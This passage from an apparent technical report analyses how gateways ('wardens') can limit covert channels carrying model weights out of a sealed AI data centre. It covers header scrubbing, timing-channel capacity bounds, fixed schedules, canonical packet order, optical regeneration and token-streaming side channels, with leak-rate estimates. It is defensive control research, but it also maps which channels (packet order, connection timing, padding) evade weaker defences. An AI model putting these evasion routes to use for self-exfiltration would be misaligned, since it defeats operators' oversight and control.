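In 2001, norm processed recorded internet traffic at 101,000 packets per second, or 397 Mbit/s, on a computer that cost less than $1,000. The test moved packets within memory, so it excluded the time needed to receive and send them. When every TCP packet appeared twice, so norm had to check the copies against each other, the rate fell to about 60,000 packets per second. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100 Mbit/s link in both directions.

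Current hardware is hundreds of times faster. According to Cankaya and colleagues, wardens built from programmable network switches, such as NetWarden, can handle 100 Gbit/s and track 200,000 connections. They also cite a Google system that processes 37 Gbit/s on one ordinary server, though it routes traffic rather than scrubbing it. Their own simulation ran at only about 39 Mbit/s because they wrote it in Python, which is slow for this work. Nobody has yet tested the complete design at full speed.

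The example facility sends out 640 Gbit/s, so seven 100-gigabit devices would have enough raw capacity. The number of packets is a greater challenge, because a gateway has to process each header no matter how little content follows it. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a 2-gigahertz processor core handling a million packets per second has time for only about 30 rules, at 100 instructions per rule. At the same speed, applying 73 rules to 400 million packets per second would take nearly 1,000 cores, which is still few compared with the facility's 200,000 GPUs. Sending ten tokens in each packet instead of one would reduce that to about 100 cores.

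The connection table could also have to hold far more entries than Cankaya and colleagues assume, which is on the order of a thousand simultaneous connections. If each customer receives 10 to 100 tokens per second, the facility is writing 4 million to 40 million answers at once. With a separate connection for each answer, the table would be 0.8 to 8 gigabytes and hold 20 to 200 times as many connections as the switch can track. The operator would have to combine customers' connections outside the boundary or divide the table among many devices.

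### Changing the rules over time

If a gateway cannot apply every rule to every packet, it could keep changing which rules it applies. Mazurczyk and colleagues tested this idea against a sender and receiver who could use any of 50 covert channels in packet headers. The gateway had one rule for each channel. The sender and receiver tried channels until they found an open one, and told each other the results over a separate link that the gateway did not control.

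A warden that kept 95% of its rules permanently active lengthened the transfer of 400 covert packets by only 1% compared with having no warden, because the sender soon found one of the few unguarded channels. A dynamic warden applied only 40% of the rules at a time but chose a new random set every two seconds. With it, the transfer took about 25% longer than with the fixed warden and required up to 35% more packets, which might make the transfer easier to detect.

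The sender could not do better by staying with a single channel. The dynamic warden would block that channel 40% of the time, so the transfer would take 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as long as with no warden. The shorter list of rules also helped honest users slightly. With a new set of rules every ten seconds, a 100-megabyte download finished about 7% sooner than with the fixed warden.

A 25% longer transfer lowers the leak rate by only a fifth, while a facility with a budget of a few kilobits per second may need to reduce leakage by a factor of a million. The fixed warden's failure is the more useful result, because it shows that a nearly complete set of rules achieves little against a sender who can search for the gap. With all 50 rules active, the warden would have blocked every channel in the test. Mazurczyk and colleagues consider a complete set of rules practically impossible on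 an open network with many protocols, but a facility that permits only two or three protocols has a much better chance of achieving one.

Mazurczyk and colleagues planned to follow up with an "adaptive" warden that selects its rules based on the traffic it has seen. According to *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a paper on hidden messages in the output of language models, Chourib and colleagues published such a design in 2021 and reported better results than with periodic rule changes. Adapting to traffic saves processing time, but a sender who understands the selection method might produce traffic that makes the warden choose the wrong rules. A facility that has enough processing capacity to apply all its rules all the time has little reason to take that risk.

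### Spreading the work across a network

Several wardens can share the work and exchange observations. A warden on the sending machine can link a suspicious packet to the program that produced it. That would help an operator looking for an intruder, but an inspector could not trust a warden running on the prover's machine.

In a large network, where the wardens are placed affects both their cost and how much traffic they cover. In *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) calculate the cheapest arrangement with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimizing yes-or-no decisions such as whether to put a warden at a given point. They also offer a faster method that finds nearly optimal arrangements. They tested both methods on artificial networks with realistic structures.

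An AI facility has only a few links to the outside, so finding the right positions for the devices is easier. The main reason to use many devices is the size of the connection table. Cankaya and colleagues suggest splitting the table among software processors deeper in the building, perhaps one for each group of several thousand accelerators. With 4,000 accelerators in a group, the example facility would need 50 processors. Each would track 80,000 to 800,000 connections and need at most 160 megabytes for its table.

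If the table is divided among processors, both directions of a connection must pass through the processor that holds its record. All the processors must also clean headers in exactly the same way. If one wrote a different constant, an outside observer could tell which part of the building a packet came from, and a hostile program could then encode a message in its choice of where to send packets from.

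## Removing information from packet timing and order

A gateway that replaces every header field can still leak information if it forwards each packet at the moment the sender chose. For example, a machine inside the facility could send one packet promptly and hold the next one back for 5 milliseconds (ms). An accomplice who taps the fiber outside could measure the gap between them, and could also see the order of the packets. Encrypting the content doesn't help, because it hides neither the timing nor the order. To remove this information, the gateway has to set when each packet leaves and in what order.

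### How much a timing channel can carry

If nothing disturbs the timing, a channel's capacity, or highest reliable rate, depends only on how many patterns the receiver can tell apart. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of different patterns that fit into *T* seconds. Over long periods, the capacity in bits per second is

*C* = log₂ *N*(*T*) / *T*

If the sender's and receiver's clocks are accurate to 1 ms, and each millisecond either contains a packet or does not, then one second has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. The capacity is therefore 1,000 bits per second, the figure Prendergast gives for a clock of this precision.

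If random delays blur the timing pattern, the receiver will confuse some messages with others. The capacity is then the largest mutual information per second that any sender can achieve. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the observed packet times reduce the receiver's uncertainty about the message.

The defender should assume that the channel has no noise except what the defender adds. Prendergast advises against counting the ordinary delays of the internet as noise that lowers the channel's capacity, because the receiver may be tapping the line much closer to the sender than the official destination is.

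Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated what a sender can get through a queue, such as a router that handles packets one at a time and takes a random time over each. The sender controls when packets arrive, and the receiver sees when they leave. If the router can handle *μ* packets per second on average, the sender submits *λ* packets per second, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, the capacity is

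*C*(*λ*) = *λ* log₂(*μ*/*λ*)

A sender who submits packets slowly has few to signal with. Submitting them too fast fills the queue, so they leave at random intervals set by the router. The best rate for the sender is *μ*/*e*, or about 37% of what the router can handle, which gives a capacity of about 0.53*μ* bits per second. A router that needs 1 ms per packet on average could leak 531 bits per second through timing alone.

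Anantharam and Verdú also proved that the exponential distribution gives the lowest capacity of any distribution with the same average. No distribution of random handling times can therefore reduce the leak below 0.53 bits per average handling time. The result also supports using exponential delays in Kang and Moskowitz's Pump.

Packet timing can carry information in addition to the packets' contents. In a 1994 conference paper with the same title, Anantharam and Verdú showed that a queue delivering one-bit packets at up to *μ* per second can carry more than *μ* bits per second. Adding one bit per packet to the formula above gives a maximum of about 1.06*μ*. A cap on a link's data rate therefore slightly understates how much information can leave over it.

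### The sender against the jammer

A defender who delays packets on purpose is known in this literature as a jammer. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, considered a queue whose normal handling time averages 1/*μ*₁ seconds and a jammer who adds 1/*μ*₂ seconds on average, in any pattern. They proved that a sender can still achieve

*μ*₁*μ*₂ / (*e*(*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)) nats per second

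A nat is about 1.44 bits. If normal handling takes 1 ms and the jammer adds 9 ms, the sender can still leak 53 bits per second. The added delay cuts the leak to a tenth of its earlier rate, but it slows honest users by the same factor because the queue also handles only a tenth as many packets.

Even 53 bits per second is too much when many connections leak in parallel. The example facility generates at least 4 million answers at once. If each answer passed through its own queue with an average handling time of 10 ms, a sender who controlled all of them could leak about 210 Mbit/s, or 1 TB of weights in under 11 hours.

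Giles and Hajek (2002), in *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels*, treated the problem as a game. The sender picks a pattern of packets to make the mutual information rate *I* as large as possible, and the jammer picks delays to make it as small as possible. Whoever has to commit first is at a disadvantage, so in general

max over senders (min over jammers *I*) ≤ min over jammers (max over senders *I*)

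The left side is what the sender can guarantee against any jammer, and the right side is the lowest limit a jammer can impose on every sender. Where the two are equal, the game has a saddle point, at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Giles and Hajek identified saddle-point strategies for the game in which packets can arrive at any instant and the jammer can delay each one only up to a fixed maximum. They showed that the value of this game is the channel's capacity. They also studied jammers with a limited average delay or a limited buffer.

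Jammers who collect packets and release them in batches at regular intervals performed well. Batches also suit the sender, because a jammer who can only delay packets must eventually release them all, so the receiver can still count them. Sending batches at regular intervals works well against a jammer with a maximum delay or a limited buffer. Sending them at random times works well when only the jammer's average delay is limited, according to *An Information-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Study of Timing Channels* (Giles, 2000), the doctoral thesis behind the paper.

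To hide the count as well, the defender has to add packets of their own.

### Random delays and random dummy packets

Adding a random delay to each packet is easy and needs little equipment, but a receiver can average the noise away over many packets. Suppose the delays have a standard deviation of 10 ms and the sender shifts packets by only 1 ms. The noise hides the shift in any single packet, but averaging over 10,000 packets reduces the noise by a factor of √10,000, to 0.1 ms, which makes the shift easy to detect. A 100-gigabit link can send 10,000 small packets in a fifth of a millisecond, so the sender can easily repeat the shift that many times.

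*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) notes, in describing earlier defenses, that researchers have built channels that survive random delay. Prendergast adds that a defender who generates the noise knows its distribution and can at least calculate an upper limit on the leak. This makes random delay better than nothing, even though the limit is above zero.

Random dummy packets, called chaff, have a similar weakness. Prendergast tested them on a timing channel between two simulated Android phones. Even a fairly low rate of chaff caused many errors in a message containing map coordinates, because every extra packet looked like an extra symbol and displaced all the bits after it. An 8-bit message took only about 12 ms, so the chaff had to be frequent enough to land within that time. Prendergast expected error correction to reduce the effect but did not have time to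 test more robust channels.

A defender could instead try to detect the signaling. Prendergast surveys tests that look for unusually regular gaps between packets, or gaps that cluster around a few values. A sender can defeat some of these tests by imitating the statistics of ordinary traffic. Ordinary traffic may also already be very regular, so that a hidden message makes it less regular. The defender then has to compare the traffic with a baseline for that particular service. Detection is useful as an alarm, but it doesn't produce a number that the defender could compare with a leakage budget.

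### Releasing packets on a fixed schedule

Prendergast compares random delay with quantization, in which the gateway releases packets only at fixed ticks. Suppose a connection carries 100 packets per second and the receiver's clock is accurate to 1 ms. If the sender can choose among ten delays for each packet, each packet carries log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits, and the leak is about 332 bits per second. With a tick every 10 ms, the sender can signal only by sending or not sending a packet at each tick, so the leak falls to 100 bits per second.

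To close the channel completely, the gateway sends a packet at every tick. If no real packet is waiting, it sends a dummy of the same size, since a difference in length would reveal which packets were real. An observer on the fiber sees the same stream regardless of how much real traffic there is, so the timing channel has zero residual bandwidth.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the schedule stays the same. If the gateway speeds up whenever the facility is busy, a program inside can signal by making it busy. The leak is small if the speed changes rarely and there are few speeds to choose from. For example, a gateway that picks one of 16 speeds every hour reveals at most 4 bits an hour, or about 0.001 bits per second. A timetable of speed changes that the operator fixes in advance reveals nothing, because nobody inside can influence it.

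Dummy packets must also look real to the receiver, and Prendergast treats the case where this is impossible as the worst one. An observer on the fiber may see only encrypted packets, but a customer who decrypts the stream knows which packets contained part of an answer. If that customer is the accomplice, the machine inside can send one bit per slot by either having a token ready or not. A facility with 400 million slots per second could then leak up to 400 Mbit/s, even if its packets leave at perfectly regular intervals.

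The gateway can prevent this by holding each answer until it is complete and then releasing it at a constant pace, so that no slot is empty until the answer ends. The customer waits longer for the first word. A 500-token answer that a model writes at 50 tokens per second would start 10 seconds late. Buffering only part of the answer shortens the wait but does not rule out gaps, because the machine inside can stall until the buffer runs out. With a partial buffer, the operator needs a rule for what the gateway does after a stall.

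### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a compromise in which the schedule may change, but every change makes the next one less likely. The mitigator is a device or program that delays outputs and treats the system producing them as a black box. It predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at exactly that time, even if it is ready earlier. If an output isn't ready by then, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule. A period with no failed predictions is called an epoch.

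In the simplest version, each failure doubles the interval between outputs. Here is a short run that starts with one output per second:

| Output | Ready at | Predicted for | Released at | Interval in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 2.9 s | 3 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| 4 | 4.5 s | 4 s (missed), then 6 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| 5 | 5.2 s | 8 s | 8 s | 2 s |
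| 6 | 9.1 s | 10 s | 10 s | 2 s |

The receiver sees outputs at 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. It can tell from these times that the only failure came after the third output, but not that the fourth was half a second late or that the fifth was nearly three seconds early. The next failure would lengthen the interval to 4 seconds.

Doubling keeps the number of failures small. The first failure takes at least 1 second to occur, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, so *n* failures need at least 2^*n* − 1 seconds. In *T* seconds there can be no more than log₂(*T* + 1) failures, and so at most log₂(*T* + 1) + 1 epochs. To describe the whole run, the receiver needs only the number of outputs in each epoch. If there are *M* outputs in all, each of these numbers takes at most log₂(*M* + 1) bits. The total leakage is therefore at most

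log₂(*M* + 1) × (log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) bits

With up to one output per second, the bound on the leak is about 285 bits after a day and only slightly more than double that, 645 bits, after a year. Averaged over the year, that is at most about 0.00002 bits per second.

A 256-bit key would still fit within the first day's 285 bits. But a program that tried to use the whole allowance would make the service unusable. After 16 failures, the interval would be 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours, and the operator would surely investigate. Restarting the mitigator at its original speed gives the program a fresh allowance, so restarts should be rare and need someone's approval.

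Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, adapted the method to services that answer requests from many clients. Their mitigator can base its predictions on anything that is already public, including when a request arrived and what type it is. It schedules output *i* for

*S*(*i*) = max(arrival time of the request, time the system becomes free) + predicted computing time

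The time at which the system becomes free is also predicted, so a program cannot shift the schedule just by keeping the system busy. An AI service could treat the prompt's length as public information, because the customer already knows it.

With several types of request, the operator has to decide whether a failure on one type should slow the others. Slowing only the type that failed keeps the service fast, but the leakage then grows in proportion to the number of types. Slowing every type keeps the leakage low, but one unpredictable type spoils the service for all. Zhang and colleagues' compromise gives each type a grace period of *l* failures that affect only itself, after which its failures count against everyone. With *R* types, the bound becomes

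log₂(*M* + 1) × ((*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) bits

If no request can take longer than some maximum, that maximum replaces *T*, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers tested this on a website with seven types of request, a grace period of five failures and a maximum of 300 seconds. For 100,000 requests, the formula gives about 750 bits, and they reported a bound of under 850 bits. Pages took around 30% longer to load.

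The term with *R* can make the bound too large to be useful for large AI services. If the mitigator treated each of 4 million customers as a separate type, the bound for 100,000 requests would exceed 66 million bits even without any grace period. The operator would have to sort requests into a handful of types, and some customers would have to wait for a schedule made for slower requests.

Critics doubt that predictions work well outside simple services. The Deterland paper argues that the workload of a practical virtual machine is hard to predict, and that a mitigator cannot tell harmless variations in timing from dangerous ones, so it slows both. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues examined defenses that hide how long a program runs and found that predictive mitigation gives general-purpose programs insufficient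 and unpredictably biased protection. Protection can be this uneven even when total leakage is low. If one secret in a thousand makes a program run ten times as long, a single failed prediction can expose that secret while adding almost nothing to the average leakage.

Generating tokens is more regular than running arbitrary programs, so timing predictions should fail less often in an AI facility. But a hostile program can deliberately make them fail, so a fixed schedule is safer wherever the operator has enough bandwidth for the dummy packets. Predictive mitigation is better suited to deciding when an answer starts, because a fixed schedule cannot set that time in advance.

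### Packet counts and packet order on a 100-gigabit link

Cankaya and colleagues apply re-timing to an AI facility's uplink. Their gateway stores arriving packets for a window, 10 ms in their example, then releases them at the full speed of the link. Exact arrival times within the window no longer matter. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry 125 megabytes in 10 ms, or about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes.

If the gateway adds no dummies, the sender can still choose how many packets each window contains. A choice among 625,000 values carries log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, so at 100 windows per second the link leaks 1.9 kbit/s. One link would just fit within the prudent budget of 2.5 kbit/s for a 1 TB model, but the example facility needs seven, which together could leak over 13 kbit/s.

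Monitoring the traffic for large swings helps little. Even if the sender can vary the packet count over only 2% of its range, 12,500 values remain, so each window still carries nearly 14 bits. Lengthening the window from 10 ms to 100 ms is more effective. Each window then holds ten times as many packets, which adds only about 3 bits, but there are a tenth as many windows, so the leak falls to about 230 bits per second.

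Packet order is a much bigger problem. If connections A, B and C each send one packet in a window, the packets can travel in six orders (ABC, ACB and so on), which is enough to convey 2.6 bits. With 1,000 connections, the number of orders is 1000! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000), which is enough to convey about 8,500 bits. That is about 450 times what the sender could convey by varying the count.

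That window is nearly empty, however. If the 1,000 connections fill the link with 625 packets each, the sender can choose which connection comes next at almost every position, so each position carries close to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

| What the sender controls in each 10 ms window | Bits per window | Leak rate | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets, up to 625,000 | 19 | 1.9 kbit/s | About 130 years |
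| Order of 1,000 packets, one per connection | 8,500 | 850 kbit/s | About 109 days |
| Order of 625,000 packets from 1,000 connections | 6.2 million | 620 Mbit/s | 3.6 hours |
| Nothing (fixed counts, canonical order) | 0 | 0 | Never |

An accomplice needs to see the merged stream to read the order, which is plausible if the prover controls the line beyond the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues point out that most research on timing channels considers only one connection at a time and so misses this channel. Favorable test results may therefore not cover it. Uttarwar and Dakhane (2025), in *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden*, report that their warden effectively prevented covert timing communication in experiments, but a gateway that evened out the delays on each connection separately could still let the sender choose how the connections interleave.

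Cankaya and colleagues' remedy is to send a fixed number of packets per connection in every window, in a canonical order, meaning an order that the gateway assigns. It could work as follows:

1. When a connection opens, the gateway gives it a random place in the order. Places must not depend on which connection opened first, because the sender controls that.
2. In every window, the gateway goes through the connections in order and sends the same number of packets for each.
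3. If a connection has too few packets, the gateway fills the gap with dummies. If it has too many, the rest wait for the next window.

With several links, the gateway also has to choose which connection uses which link, since that choice could carry information too.

The stream now changes only when a connection opens or closes. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to reduce the leak substantially but do not give a figure, and the remaining leak depends heavily on how often connections change. If every answer in the example facility has its own connection and is 1,000 tokens long, about 400,000 connections close every second. If the sender can delay each closing by up to a second, it can choose among 100 windows, which encodes 6.6 bits per closing. The total leak would be about 2.7 Mbit/s, enough to send out 1 TB in five weeks.

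Long-lived connections avoid most of this leak. If the facility kept 1,000 connections open and replaced each once a day, the choice of window for each replacement would carry about 23 bits, for a total leak of about 0.3 bits per second. The gateway could remove the remaining leak by replacing connections on its own schedule.

Each long-lived connection would carry answers for many customers, and the order of those answers could become a new covert channel. Encrypting the connection would hide the order from an observer on the fiber, but not from the server that unpacks it or from customers who compare when their answers arrived. The gateway therefore also has to apply fixed counts and a canonical order to the answers inside each connection. The simplest arrangement is a fixed number of customer slots that never open or close, with dummy answers in the unused ones. The server outside has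 to remove the dummies before customers see them, so an operator who does not trust that server has to assume it can tell which slots are in use.

### Receiving the light and sending it again

So far the gateway has controlled packets, but a sender could also hide a message in the light that carries them through the fiber. An ordinary receiver typically checks only whether the light is bright or dim. A sender with modified equipment could also vary the light's polarization (the direction in which the wave vibrates) or its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), and an accomplice with a suitable detector could read the variations. Inspecting packets would not reveal the message, because the bits would be the same.

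A gateway that stores packets also closes these optical channels. Its receiver converts the incoming light into bits and stores them in memory, and a separate laser then sends them out as new light. The bits don't record the polarization, phase or small variations in brightness of the incoming light, so the new light doesn't carry any information hidden in them. The defender doesn't need to know which property the sender was using, so this method is much easier to rely on than checking for a list of optical tricks.

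The same step removes timing differences too small for the packet schedule to eliminate. An Ethernet link sends filler symbols between packets, and a sender could signal by varying their number. The gateway discards the original filler and inserts its own. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the gateway sends at the link's maximum rate, which leaves no variable-length gaps to exploit.

The outgoing laser must run on its own clock. Some network equipment derives its outgoing clock from the incoming signal, which could let tiny variations in the sender's timing pass through. The receiving and sending halves also need separate, filtered power, or activity in the receiving half could slightly change the laser's brightness.

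A passive optical splitter divides light between two fibers without regenerating it, so both copies keep the polarization and phase that the sender gave them. A splitter can let a second party watch a link, but on the facility's side of the gateway it would give that party the original light, including any hidden signals. Any splitter that feeds equipment outside the prover's control therefore belongs after the new laser.

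## Counting the cost of shaped traffic

A fixed schedule removes information from packet timing, but packets have to wait for their slots, and dummy packets use up bandwidth. Researchers have built several systems that control the timing of real traffic and have measured these overheads. *The Silence of the LANs* (Schulz, Sadeghi and Varadharajan) and *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen) assume a hostile sender inside the network who signals to an accomplice outside. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues) and *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) assume honest senders and an eavesdropper who tries to learn their secrets from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

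| System | Hostile sender inside? | Test traffic | Speed | Delay | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec gateway, Schulz and colleagues | Yes | Transfers between two sites | 169 Mbit/s, down from 201 | 1.9 ms for a request and reply, up from 0.7 | 24% of the link's traffic, up from 10% |
| NetWarden, Xing and colleagues | Yes, except in message content | Data-center transfers | Transfers take 0.06% longer on average | Up to 101 nanoseconds per packet in the switch | No dummies |
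| Pacer, Mehta and colleagues | No | Medical web pages | 14% fewer pages per second | 10 to 18 times as long per page | Padding of 143% |
| NetShaper, Sabzi and colleagues | No | Web pages and video | About 88% of a 10 Gbit/s link | 30 to 77 ms for a small file | Less per user as more users share the link |

### An encrypted link between two sites

IPsec is a standard method of encrypting traffic between an organization's sites. A gateway at each site wraps every packet inside an encrypted one. Schulz and colleagues found eight covert channels that still work despite this encryption. The outbound channels can together carry more than 18 bits per packet, with nearly half of those bits encoded in the packet's size.

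The gateway resets the exposed header fields and sends packets of equal size at controlled intervals. To reduce padding, it splits large packets and fits small ones into the empty space in others.

When the link ran constantly at its maximum rate with 1,422-byte packets, only 58 Mbit/s remained for honest users, compared with 201 Mbit/s under ordinary encryption. Using 800-byte packets left 75 Mbit/s, probably because the gateway added less padding to TCP's small acknowledgements.

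Constant sending also prevents TCP from relieving congestion. TCP slows down when a route is overloaded, but the gateway then adds dummy packets to keep the rate constant, so the overload continues. Schulz and colleagues therefore consider constant sending impractical except on private or dedicated lines. An AI company could lease such a line to connect its gateway to an outside server that removes the dummies.

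For shared lines, the researchers let the gateway adjust its packet size and rate to demand, but limited the number of adjustments. In the speed test, the gateway got one adjustment every ten seconds and could save unused ones for busy periods. It raised the rate enough to avoid needing another increase soon, and lowered it only when it had adjustments to spare. This raised the speed to 169 Mbit/s.

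The gateway chooses among 15 packet sizes and 250 rates, so an observer can learn at most log₂(15 × 250), or about 11.9, bits from each adjustment. With one adjustment every ten seconds, the leak averages at most 1.2 bits per second. Schulz and colleagues quote 0.6 bits per second, but they assume one adjustment every 20 seconds, which is slower than the setting used in the speed test. At 1.2 bits per second, 1 TB of weights would take over 200,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take under four minutes, or less if the gateway had saved up unused adjustments.

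These leak rates were calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the gateway keeps exactly to its schedule. Earlier researchers had found that a heavily loaded gateway drifts off schedule, which leaks about 0.16 bits per second. The prototype measures its own drift and compensates for it, but confirming that this works would require specialized hardware. The shaping also caused noticeable delays when the researchers replayed the web browsing of 60 to 80 simultaneous users.

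### Recovering lost TCP speed

NetWarden uses a programmable switch to clean every packet's headers. Re-timing packets requires more storage than the switch has, so an attached server does it. To reduce the server's load, the switch compares the gaps between packets with those in samples of normal traffic and flags suspicious connections for statistical tests. The server re-times only the connections that fail these tests.

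Holding packets back slows TCP more than one might expect. A TCP sender can have only a limited amount of unacknowledged data in transit, called its window, so

speed ≈ window / round-trip time

A connection with a 1-megabyte window and a 10 ms round trip can carry about 100 megabytes per second. If the gateway adds 5 ms to the round trip, the speed falls to about 67 megabytes per second. In one of Xing and colleagues' tests, re-timing lowered the sending rate by 25%.

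NetWarden recovers the speed by acknowledging the data itself, when the receiver's acknowledgement would have arrived without the delay. It keeps a copy of each packet until the real acknowledgement comes, in case the packet gets lost. This technique cut the average increase in transfer time, compared with no defense, from 9.8% to 0.06%, and the worst increase from 47.7% to 1.8%. A proxy has the same advantage, since it also acknowledges data on the receiver's behalf.

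The defense reduced the share of timing-signal bits the accomplice read correctly from nearly 100% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. However, it re-times traffic only after detecting a signal, so a sender who imitates normal traffic well enough avoids re-timing altogether. The test therefore does not give an upper limit on the leak.

NetWarden also leaves 2 bits per packet in TCP's window field, because removing those too would interfere with legitimate transfers. At the example facility's 400 million packets per second, that is 800 Mbit/s, enough to leak 1 TB in under three hours. The switch can register only 1,200 new connections per second, while the facility would open about 400,000 per second if every answer used its own connection. NetWarden's technique for preserving speed would be useful in a sealed facility, but its detection and its treatment of the window field are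 too weak.

### Protection from an eavesdropper

Mehta and colleagues designed Pacer for cloud companies, whose customers share machines and network links. One customer can infer the pattern of another's traffic from slowdowns in its own traffic. In the researchers' test, this method recognized streamed videos with 96% accuracy.

Pacer sorts a website's files into groups, pads all the files in a group to the same size and sends them on the same schedule. The sending program runs in the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Every 120 microseconds, it prepares a batch of packets slightly early and holds them until their scheduled time, so variations in preparation time do not affect when they leave. Using two processor cores, the program could send 7.67 Gbit/s over a 10 Gbit/s network card.

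Larger groups hide more but need more padding. Sorting 6,879 medical pages into three groups more than doubled the average amount of data sent. A more aggressive timetable cut the delay from 10–18 times the original to 3–5 times, but then late pages timed out and peak throughput fell by about 30%. Video viewers saw no interruptions because their players download several segments ahead. In a test with four videos, Pacer cut a classifier's accuracy from near-perfect to 25%, the same as guessing.

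Pacer relies on the website's own software to choose the group for each response without regard to secrets. A hostile program could instead encode a message in its choice of groups. With three groups, it could send log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits per page. The dummy packets also hide the real traffic only from observers who cannot decrypt it. Mehta and colleagues contrast this with predictive mitigation, which has to assume that the receiver can tell real packets from dummies.

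NetShaper hides the amount of traffic by adding random noise. At regular intervals, it counts the bytes waiting to leave, adds a random positive or negative number to the count, and sends that many bytes. If there are too few real bytes, it adds dummy bytes, and if there are too many, the rest wait.

The guarantee takes the form of differential privacy, a method originally developed to protect people's records in databases. Take any two streams of traffic, *S* and *S*′, that differ by no more than a chosen number of bytes, Δ. For any set *R* of patterns that an eavesdropper might see,

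P(pattern in *R*, given *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(pattern in *R*, given *S*′) + δ

Here ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, no pattern is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other. If ε is 200, the factor is about 10⁸⁷, which is practically no guarantee. Halving the privacy loss in each interval requires doubling the noise.

In Sabzi and colleagues' video tests, keeping ε to 1 over four intervals required noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes per interval. A standard deviation of less than 0.3 megabytes, which corresponds to an ε of about 200, was enough to defeat a classifier that had identified unprotected videos with 99% accuracy. They acknowledge that such a large ε has no theoretical value, so an operator who chooses the lower noise level is relying on today's classifiers not improving much. The privacy loss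 also builds up over time, so an ε of 1 over five seconds becomes about 9 after five minutes and 39 after an hour.

For a small file, the average response time was 30 ms with 10 ms intervals, 51 ms with 50 ms intervals and 77 ms with 100 ms intervals. These figures fit a fixed delay of about 26 ms plus half an interval, the average wait for the next release. Shortening the interval below 10 ms would therefore reduce the response time only slightly unless the software also became faster.

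The noise protects everyone sharing the link, so the extra traffic per user falls as more people join. At roughly 11 simultaneous videos or 40 page downloads, NetShaper needed less extra traffic than Pacer. It needed about a thousandth as much as sending constantly at a rate sized for 1,000 users.

But the noise does not grow with the number of users, which is a weakness against a hostile sender. A program that controls 100 connections can change the total by 100 times Δ, which weakens the guarantee for each interval from ε to 100ε. The program can also repeat its signal so that an accomplice can average out the noise. Sabzi and colleagues explicitly exclude programs that leak their own secrets. An inspector therefore could not use NetShaper's ε as a leakage budget, though an operator could use the system to protect customers' privacy.

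### Answers sent one token at a time

When a chatbot service streams an answer token by token, encryption hides the text but adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so an eavesdropper can tell how long each token is. The eavesdropper can also learn from the timing, since some services use shortcuts that generate easy tokens faster.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize the subject of a conversation this way. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations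 without any false alarms for 17 of the models. They advise caution about this estimate because it extrapolates well beyond their test data.

The researchers tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI. The scores measure how well a classifier finds the target conversations without false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%.

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
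|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data per token |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in clumps |
| Dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching was unusually ineffective at protecting GPT-4o mini. In simulations with most of the other models tested, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. But services that already sent tokens in batches were not reliably safe. The best classifier still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. An operator therefore has to test batching on their own service.

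OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after the researchers warned them. McDonald and Bar Or think the padded service probably no longer poses a practical risk under current techniques. They preferred random dummies to constant timing because dummies do not delay the real tokens.

Random padding can increase leakage when the sender is hostile. If a program inside the facility can choose among 32 padding lengths, it can hide 5 bits in each token, or 2 Gbit/s across the example facility. Replay verification would not detect this, because the padding is supposed to be random. The gateway therefore has to set the packet size itself, and no program inside the facility can be allowed to influence it.

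A simpler solution is to send only token numbers across the boundary, using the same number of bits for each. The length of a token then carries no information, even without padding. A server outside can convert the numbers to text and add random padding to protect customers' privacy on the public internet.

### Delay at the example facility

A re-timing gateway delays each packet twice. The packet waits for the current window to close, then waits its turn while the gateway sends the window's packets. Each wait averages half a window, so the total delay averages one window and never exceeds two.

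Suppose a model produces a token every 30 ms. The average delay is a third of that interval with a 10 ms window and just over three times the interval with a 100 ms window. The delay does not accumulate from token to token, because the model does not wait for the customer to receive one token before producing the next. A 500-token answer takes 15 seconds to produce, so a 100 ms delay adds less than 1% to the total time.

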